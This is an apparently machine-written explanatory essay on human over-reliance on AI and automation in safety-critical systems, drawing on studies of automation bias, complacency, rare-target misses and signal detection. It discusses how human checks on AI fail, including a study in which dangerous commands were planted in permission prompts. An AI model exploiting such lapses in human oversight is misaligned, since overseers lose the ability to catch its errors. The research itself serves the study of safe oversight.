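# Over-reliance on AI in safety-critical systems where failures are rare and far-reaching

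## The problem in outline

Over-reliance on AI means depending on an AI system's output more than its correctness in a given case warrants. It is most serious in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do large, lasting damage. Operators of such systems usually assign a person to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI is almost always right, that person gets little practice at catching mistakes and has little reason to look for them.

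A study from the AI company Anthropic shows the effect on a small scale. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

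Working developers see far longer runs of harmless requests than that. Anthropic reports that they get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day and approve 97% of them, so a developer may approve thousands of harmless requests before a harmful one arrives.

The figures have limitations. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a company's database might read more closely. Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in a low score for people. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who click quickly get there sooner and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command was placed at random. Still, about 83% missed it early on, when fatigue can hardly have been the reason. When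 Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they suggest that the inattention depends on the kind of request and is not a fixed trait of the people.

### Safety-critical systems and reliance on them

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists power grid control, radiation therapy machines, satellite control and anti-lock brakes among safety-critical systems. Engineers in these fields treat risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. An extremely rare reactor meltdown can therefore pose as much risk as daily car crashes. A system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates.

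Mature safety-critical fields have very low failure rates. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Whether an AI is reliable enough depends on the job. One that is right 99.9% of the time would be a remarkable diagnostician, but if it made one decision per flight and each error brought down the aircraft, it would be about 9,000 times as dangerous as the jets of 2022.

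Five sectors illustrate the range of safety-critical systems. An electricity grid must balance supply and demand at every moment, and a wrong control action in one place can black out a region. Medical devices such as ventilators and diagnostic scanners affect one patient at a time, but many hospitals may use the same model. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over when its software misjudges a situation. Repair crews can almost never reach a satellite, so its operators can correct it only by radio. A modern car's brakes and stability control run on firmware, which is software built into a device to control its hardware, and a manufacturer may install the same firmware in hundreds of thousands of cars.

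A person relies on one of these systems by acting on its output or leaving it to act. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a monitor and still have to rely on it because the ward has no other. In the experiments the paper reviews, over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Under-reliance also includes ignoring a system or switching it off. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that search software for security flaws, uses the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for the two errors and identifies false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse.

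These definitions are hard to apply to a system that rarely fails. Someone who accepts ten thousand correct outputs without reading them has a perfect record, but would have accepted a wrong one too. Raees and Papangelis call this compliance and distinguish it from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Counting accepted errors reveals the problem only after an error occurs, and in a safety-critical system that error may already have caused an accident.

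There is also little research on reliance among trained professionals such as grid controllers and radiologists, where it would be most useful. Of the 22 experiments with objective measures that Raees and Papangelis found, 20 tested novices, mostly on tasks from education, business or leisure. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

### What the AI does and where the person stands

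AI can have three roles in safety-critical systems. It can advise a person, for example by marking a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist, who decides what to do. It can control a machine while a person supervises. Or it can write the software that controls the machine, as Claude Code could for a maker of brake controllers.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, distinguish between AI that gives advice and AI that controls equipment in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, their guidance for plants and networks that run physical processes. An AI's recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedures for approving changes. An AI that acts directly on the controls calls for more caution, because a problem can escalate before the operators know of it. The agencies add that large language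 models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly sorts AI applications into those that assist a person, those that cooperate with a person, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent.

When AI writes software, reviewers have days or weeks to examine the code before the machine runs, whereas the supervisor of an aircraft may have seconds to respond. But a fault the reviewers miss goes into every copy of the product, and by the time it appears, nobody is reviewing that code any more. Standards bodies have started to address this use of AI. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a 2026 draft from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC that has an annex on AI-based software tools.

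The person's position also varies. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and can intervene. The terms are not always used this strictly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "in the loop" to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. Lawmakers sometimes ask for both positions at once. An article in the JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law and technology journal, describes a Californian proposal to require both real-time monitoring of AI in critical infrastructure and human approval before it acts.

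Oversight can fail differently depending on whether a person is in the loop or on it. In the loop, people who must approve a long series of prompts stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Many then choose to leave the loop. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. On the loop, a person has to notice that something is wrong, and the machine may give no sign of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a common but mistaken assumption that an automated system will hand over control when it meets an unusual situation. Many systems cannot detect the limits of their own competence, and one that does register high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the decision on. The same document points out that when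 people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. EASA likewise warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

### The central argument

The case for worrying about over-reliance in these systems runs as follows.

1. The AI system is nearly always right.
2. People therefore check it less.
3. Its failures fall in rare conditions that training and tests barely cover.
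4. In a safety-critical system a failure reaches far, or nobody can undo it.
5. So the human check is weakest where it matters most.

Parts of this argument are already common. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' judgements, remarked that generative AI is "nearly accurate", so people lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting it for everything. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a technical failure compounded by a human one, in which a model with high scores omits a safety signal and users made complacent by those scores do not look for it. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) asks of the review of nuclear safety documents, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Stein worries less about an unreliable tool, because an institution would soon abandon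 it.

Every one of the premises is open to dispute, and each needs testing against what has happened in the five sectors.

An AI may be nearly always right at one job but not at another, as the aviation figures show. CISA and ASD's ACSC doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions in industrial plants on its own. When a system errs often, under-reliance is the more likely problem, because operators tire of its alarms and switch it off.

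The best-supported claim is that people check less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools. People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, and so make errors they would otherwise avoid. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and concludes that the bias can lead knowledgeable users into even obvious mistakes.

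But Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of this effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and that long-term evidence is scarce. They studied general-purpose AI such as chatbots, so the finding may not apply to the specialised model inside a flight controller. According to Stein, expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it, and a sense of personal accountability reduces the errors. Checking less can also be sensible, as it is with a pocket calculator. It is a problem only if people reduce their checking more than the machine's record in that particular situation justifies.

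On failures in rare conditions, Bengio and colleagues state that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system may fail. They add that computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often demand. The objection is that many failures occur in ordinary conditions, as in Anthropic's study, where the dangerous command was an ordinary line of text in an ordinary session. Good tests have a fair chance of exposing such faults before anyone depends on the AI.

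How far a failure spreads depends partly on how industry buys its AI. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and other fields, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. But engineers have long experience of containing faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns the plant to conventional automation or manual control. If these failsafes work, a missed error may cause only an hour of downtime.

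The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits it, that an attentive person would have caught the failure. If no human reviewer could detect an error, losing vigilance makes no difference to whether it is caught. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* calls users "the last line of defense", which assumes that they can detect failures.

Complacency does the most damage where people checked well to begin with, as in much of aviation and medicine. If the AI errs in a share *p* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, an error gets through in a share *p*(1 − *c*) of all cases. In Anthropic's study, *c* fell from about 17% to about 5%, so the share of errors that got through rose from about 83% to about 95%, an increase of roughly one seventh. An AI that made one eighth fewer errors would have offset this. But if a reviewer who catches 95% of errors slips to catching 80%, four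 times as many get through, and the AI would have to make only a quarter as many errors to offset the change.

That calculation treats all errors as equal. Accounting for severity, as engineers do when they assess risk, can shift the balance again. If better AI removes the frequent, minor errors but leaves the rare, far-reaching ones, the lower error rate may do little to reduce total harm, and weaker human checking can then increase it.

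## Automation bias and complacency

People supervised autopilots and automated factories for decades before they supervised AI, and much of the evidence on over-reliance comes from those settings or from laboratory simulations of them. Researchers in those fields found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong machine advice despite available evidence against it.

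People also miss machine failures for reasons other than automation bias and complacency, such as misplaced trust and lack of skill. Suppose a program recommends the chlorine dose at a water-treatment plant, and a separate gauge shows the true level. The program's sensor sticks, and the operator approves a higher dose while the gauge shows that the level is already too high. An operator who relied on the program's recommendation, with the gauge in plain view, showed automation bias. An operator who had cut back from reading the gauge every hour to once a shift, because nothing ever went wrong, had become complacent. Misplaced trust would be a false belief about the program, for instance that it already compares its sensor with the gauge. An operator could believe that and still read the gauge because the plant's rules require it. An operator who read the gauge but did not know what level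 is safe lacked skill, and would probably have made the same mistake without the program.

The four can occur together, and researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, follow earlier reviews in using the terms interchangeably. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, instead distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have reached, which resembles complacency. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The difference matters in practice because a larger gauge might help an operator who never looked, but would do little for one who looked and still deferred to the program.

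### Bainbridge's argument

Automation can make the people who supervise it less capable, even if they have no automation bias. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and a person steps in when something goes wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice. Yet takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong with the process, so they demand more skill than normal operation.

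Taking over manual control also requires knowledge of the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

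Operators also have difficulty monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

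Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. This conflicts with the usual business case for automation.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits part of this argument. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed measurements and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Kahn and colleagues report analysts' concern that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' skills, though they also blame a flurry of confusing alerts. Stein warns against reducing the accident to automation bias. When the crew stalled the aircraft, the automation had already handed over control, and the pilots had to do a job that it had almost always done for them.

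### The founding experiments

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants had to detect the failures of an automated monitoring system, in some conditions while doing other flight tasks by hand. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. When participants had other tasks, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

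So the effect required both automation and competing work. The experiment also compared steady with changing reliability, rather than good automation with bad. Its results suggest that people relax when a machine behaves predictably, but do not by themselves establish that people relax more as the machine improves.

It also could not show how the same people would have done without automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested this, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes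 but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no alert at 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without one missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so the aid must have caused most of the first group's omission errors. At another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

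The aid still improved performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses in 100 to 88.7. Its users got about 11 more right than the students without it on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer right on the 12 it got wrong. That trade is worthwhile in a game, but if mistakes on those 12 events had been twice as serious as mistakes on the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good.

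Because students are not pilots and have little to lose by missing a simulated gauge, Kathleen Mosier tested professional pilots in flight simulators. In a study she published with Skitka and colleagues in 1998, the automation raised a false engine-fire alert. The pilots had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but Stein recounts that they did so in the simulator.

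Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people who make commission errors see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, varied the figures, and asked which engine to shut down. The students generally went with the more reliable source, and on average they did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other evidence, since they weigh it sensibly when they see it.

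The pilots Mosier studied are a reason to doubt that conclusion. They too gave a sensible answer when asked, but then acted differently in the cockpit. A written scenario shows what people think they should do, without the noise, workload and time pressure they would face when doing it.

### Attention and the degree of automation

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to bring these findings together in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both come largely from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks attends mostly to the ones that need it, and reliable automation seems to need little. Usually nothing bad follows, so the operator learns to monitor the automation even less. When it finally fails, the operator either does not look at the relevant instrument or looks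 without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

This explains why participants in the 1993 experiment did well when they had only one task, but it explains Skitka's results less well. If the students with an aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, and Skitka found no significant difference. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier work that found automation bias in people with a single task and linked it to mental load and the difficulty of verifying the machine's output. That difficulty can discourage people from checking even when they have nothing else to do.

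The effects of automation also depend on how much of the work the machine takes over. Researchers call this the degree of automation, and it rises as a machine goes from gathering information to interpreting it, recommending an action and carrying the action out. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they also left people less aware of the state of the system and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses seemed most likely when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing the action.

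That finding is close to a measurement of Bainbridge's irony. But the experiments were short, so they mostly captured lapses of attention and awareness. The slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described would add to these lapses.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified them, killing three people. Several authors treat these shootings as a standard example of automation bias.

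The Patriot missile system had three main modes. It could identify targets and leave the rest to the crew, propose targets for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stopped it. Army guidance from 2002 made the third mode the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics faulted the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

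In some of the incidents, Patriot was in the mode that requires a person to approve each engagement, and someone approved an attack on a misidentified target. That looks like a commission error, but whether it meets the definition depends on what contrary evidence the crew had time to consult, and Stein notes that conditions made independent verification difficult. Complacency fits less well, because the crews had not drifted away from careful monitoring. The Army had taught them from the start to rely on the system, and its doctrine had encouraged their misplaced trust. They also lacked skill in judging when to overrule the system, having practised drills more than judgement.

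All four concepts therefore describe part of the case, but none explains it alone. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise blamed a series of human and machine failures in its review, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. When the system fires automatically, the important decision is the earlier one to leave it in automatic mode, so the bias lies mostly with the organisation and only partly with the crew.

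Relying less on the machine has its own dangers. The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, and trains its crews to make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending.

### When checking less is reasonable

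The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe the machine, and believing a reliable system is usually the right choice. From about 2000, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, with Toshiyuki Inagaki and others, developed this point into the main objection to the idea of complacency. Attention is limited, so a sensible person directs it where it is most likely to matter and only occasionally checks a source that is rarely wrong. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that the person checked the source less often than an ideal observer would have.

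Whether it is reasonable to stop checking an AI system's output depends partly on how much an uncaught error would cost. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, a check reveals an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a check costs *k*. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *k*. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a check finds 80% of errors and each check costs $1, then checking pays whenever an uncaught error would cost more than $1,250. For most office work, a person might reasonably stop checking. If an uncaught error would cost $1 million, checking pays until the error rate falls below one in 800,000. No individual operator will see enough cases to learn from experience that a system is that reliable.

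The objection is therefore strongest when little is at stake, or when *k* is high because looking at one instrument means neglecting another. For Patriot crews, *k* was high because pausing to verify a target could have let a real missile through.

To supply the missing standard, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, then applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. The findings do not clearly support either side. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that task high reliability did not justify checking the automation less often. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse.

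Another possible standard is the person's own beliefs. Skitka asked the students with an aid how often its instructions were right. Their average estimate was 82%, and the true figure was 94%. They therefore believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they knew that the gauges were always right. They could have checked any instruction by glancing at the gauges, but they still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. Moray's objection could justify this if checking the gauges had made them much worse at the joystick task, but the students who looked for every event themselves did no worse at it.

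That is good evidence that at least some automation bias is an error and not an efficient use of attention, but it covers only commission errors in one laboratory task. In a working control room, people usually don't know *p* or *d* well enough to tell whether a particular operator checks too little. An organisation can still estimate *L*. It could decide from the stakes how much checking a job needs and treat anything less as a problem, even if checking less seems sensible to the operator.

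### Causes other than trust

The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but still over-relied on it, which fits poorly with the common view that people over-rely on machines because they trust them too much. More recent research on AI has similar findings. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with a total of 19,774 participants. Trust mattered in many of them, but in one study that measured its contribution, it explained at most 24% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. Radiologists in another study rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it.

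The review also found that professional experience gave the most consistent protection, though many experts still followed wrong advice. People who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. People who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

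Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, participants deciding on teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's advice mainly when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. A supervisor who used a system's advice this selectively would catch its errors only when they contradicted what the supervisor already believed.

The most common measure in these studies was how often people agreed with wrong AI advice. Used alone, that measure doesn't separate automation bias from lack of skill, since some of those people would have given the same wrong answer without the advice. Skitka avoided this problem for omission errors by including a group with no aid. Some of the medical studies in the review also recorded how doctors did without AI, and those comparisons are more informative.

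### Slow work

Most of this research involves decisions that take seconds or minutes. Much of the work that organisations now give to AI is slower, such as reviewing the safety documents for a nuclear reactor, which can take months. Stein argues that over-reliance can develop there too, through habit rather than time pressure.

A reviewer who uses an AI to screen long technical submissions may see its findings hold up for months. The documents are hard to read in full, so accepting the AI's summary saves much effort. Over time, the reviewer comes to treat the lack of a flagged problem as evidence that a document has none, and so makes omission errors by missing problems the AI failed to flag. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand also lose the skill they would need to notice when the AI does one badly, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual control skills. When several people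 sign off on a review, each may assume that someone else has verified the AI's work.

Slow review also has advantages, as Stein acknowledges. It usually passes through several layers of staff, and reviewers must justify their conclusions in writing, though this is no safeguard if they merely copy the AI's reasoning. In the experiments Romeo and Conti reviewed, people under a tight deadline relied more on the AI's answer, and people who had longer to look at a problem first were more willing to trust their own judgement.

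Stein describes the argument as anticipatory, because regulators have barely begun to use AI in this way and there is little direct evidence. The laboratory studies lasted hours at most, so a habit that takes two years to form would not appear in them. Extra time may protect reviewers at first, but they may gradually stop using it to check. Testing this would mean following the same reviewers for years and planting errors for them to find.

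## Why people miss rare failures

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is helping them. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled x-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Wolfe described a similar experiment with guns and knives in the Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when 20 of 40 bags contained one, and about 40% when 20 of 1,000 bags did.

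Volunteers have little at stake, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists who screen women for breast cancer. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic.

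The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder for real patients. But the laboratory may also have made the readers more willing to report a positive result, since no healthy woman would be called back for more tests. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

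People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game, who looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same holds for people who check AI, catching its common mistakes may do little to prepare them for one it makes once a year.

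### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is uncertain. In this theory, a person can miss a fault because of low sensitivity or a strict criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a fault from a normal case, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before saying "fault".

Suppose an inspector scores each case by how suspicious it looks. Normal cases score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The distance between the two averages, written *d′*, is the inspector's sensitivity, in this case 2. The scores overlap, so wherever the inspector sets the criterion, some faults will fall below it and some normal cases above it. If a share *p* of cases is faulty, the criterion that produces the fewest errors in total is

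criterion = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

When half the cases are faulty, the second term is zero and the best criterion is 1. The inspector then misses about 16% of faults. When 1% of cases are faulty, the best criterion is about 3.3, well above the score of a typical fault, so the same inspector misses about 90% of faults.

In 10,000 cases with 100 faults, this inspector makes about 95 errors: 90 misses and 5 false alarms. Keeping the old criterion of 1 would cut the misses to 16 but raise about 1,570 false alarms. An inspector who never reported a fault would make 100 errors, only about 5 more than the best possible score. Judging inspectors by overall accuracy would therefore give them almost no reason to look for faults.

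The best criterion changes if a miss matters more than a false alarm. Weighting each miss *w* times as heavily changes the logarithm to ln((1 − *p*)/(*p* × *w*)). With faults in 1% of cases and a weight of 99, the criterion returns to 1 and the miss rate to 16%, but the inspector raises about 19 false alarms for every fault found. Better sensitivity keeps misses low with fewer false alarms. An inspector with a *d′* of 4 who simply minimised total errors would miss about 20% of the rare faults and raise about 8 false alarms in 10,000 cases.

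People respond to stakes less than the formula recommends. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets carried a higher reward than common ones. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence affected their search more. Telling an operator that a miss would be a disaster may therefore lower the operator's criterion, but by less than the disaster would justify.

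### Feedback and expertise

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether sensitivity or the criterion changes when targets become rare. Each comparison paired a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials with one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rarer, the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On average, people distinguished targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

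When people were told after every trial whether they were right, the criterion shift (a greater reluctance to report a target when targets are rare) was about 0.97 standard deviations larger than in studies without feedback. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Summaries given after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

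People can learn that targets are rare through feedback or in other ways, such as being told. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified single images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received no feedback during the main part, but the researchers told them what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students did even worse, because pooling answers makes an error more likely when most people are wrong.

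In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. This doesn't prove that expertise makes no difference, but it agrees with the mammography study, whose radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience. Individuals do differ a great deal. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found them all. Among the 141 students Peltier and Becker tested, those who were good at finding common targets also tended to be good at finding rare ones.

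The meta-analysis probably overstates the shift somewhat. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those comparisons lacked the data they needed. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials and few went below 1%, so the analysis gives little direct evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 cases.

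### Attention that fades or wanders

Long periods of monitoring also cause people to miss failures. In 1948 Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements, and they detected fewer as time went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited is an example.

The prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, while the vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been watching. In a typical vigilance test the signal is brief, so a moment's inattention can miss it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that a screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. The prevalence effect can therefore cause a radiologist to miss a rare cancer in the first image of the day, even with unlimited time to look. Complacency, unlike the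 other two, is a response to a reliable machine. An operator supervising an AI may be subject to all three at once.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the debate over whether watchers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion to the early 1960s. Some researchers now attribute much of the decline to the criterion, which would make it more like the prevalence effect. However, in an 18-minute test described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), sensitivity fell sharply, though much less among people who received occasional feedback. Feedback can therefore reduce the vigilance decrement but worsen the prevalence effect, and its timing may matter a great deal.

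Wandering attention may also explain part of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose targets were rare missed a larger share of them. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of these misses, and rarity itself explained little more.

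Dewis and colleagues do not say that mind wandering explains everything, since that would contradict two decades of research. They gave participants no feedback, and the criterion shift tends to be smaller without it, so mind wandering may have played a larger part in their experiment than it would in others. The distinction matters to employers because breaks and varied work might help a person whose mind wanders, but would not obviously lower the criterion of someone who is paying attention and expects to find nothing.

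### Learning the odds from experience

The prevalence effect concerns people who are already looking for failures. Whether people look at all depends partly on how likely they think a failure is, and they usually base that estimate on their own experience with the system.

People who learn odds by sampling outcomes tend to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev studied this kind of learning in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some participants read the odds, and 64% of them took the certain loss. Others learned the odds by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked from each option before making one real choice, and only 28% of them took the certain loss.

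People miss rare losses largely because they take too few samples to see one. Participants typically drew about 15 samples, and someone who draws seven of those from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between the choices people make after reading the odds and those they make after sampling, though some of the gap remained when sampling error was practically eliminated.

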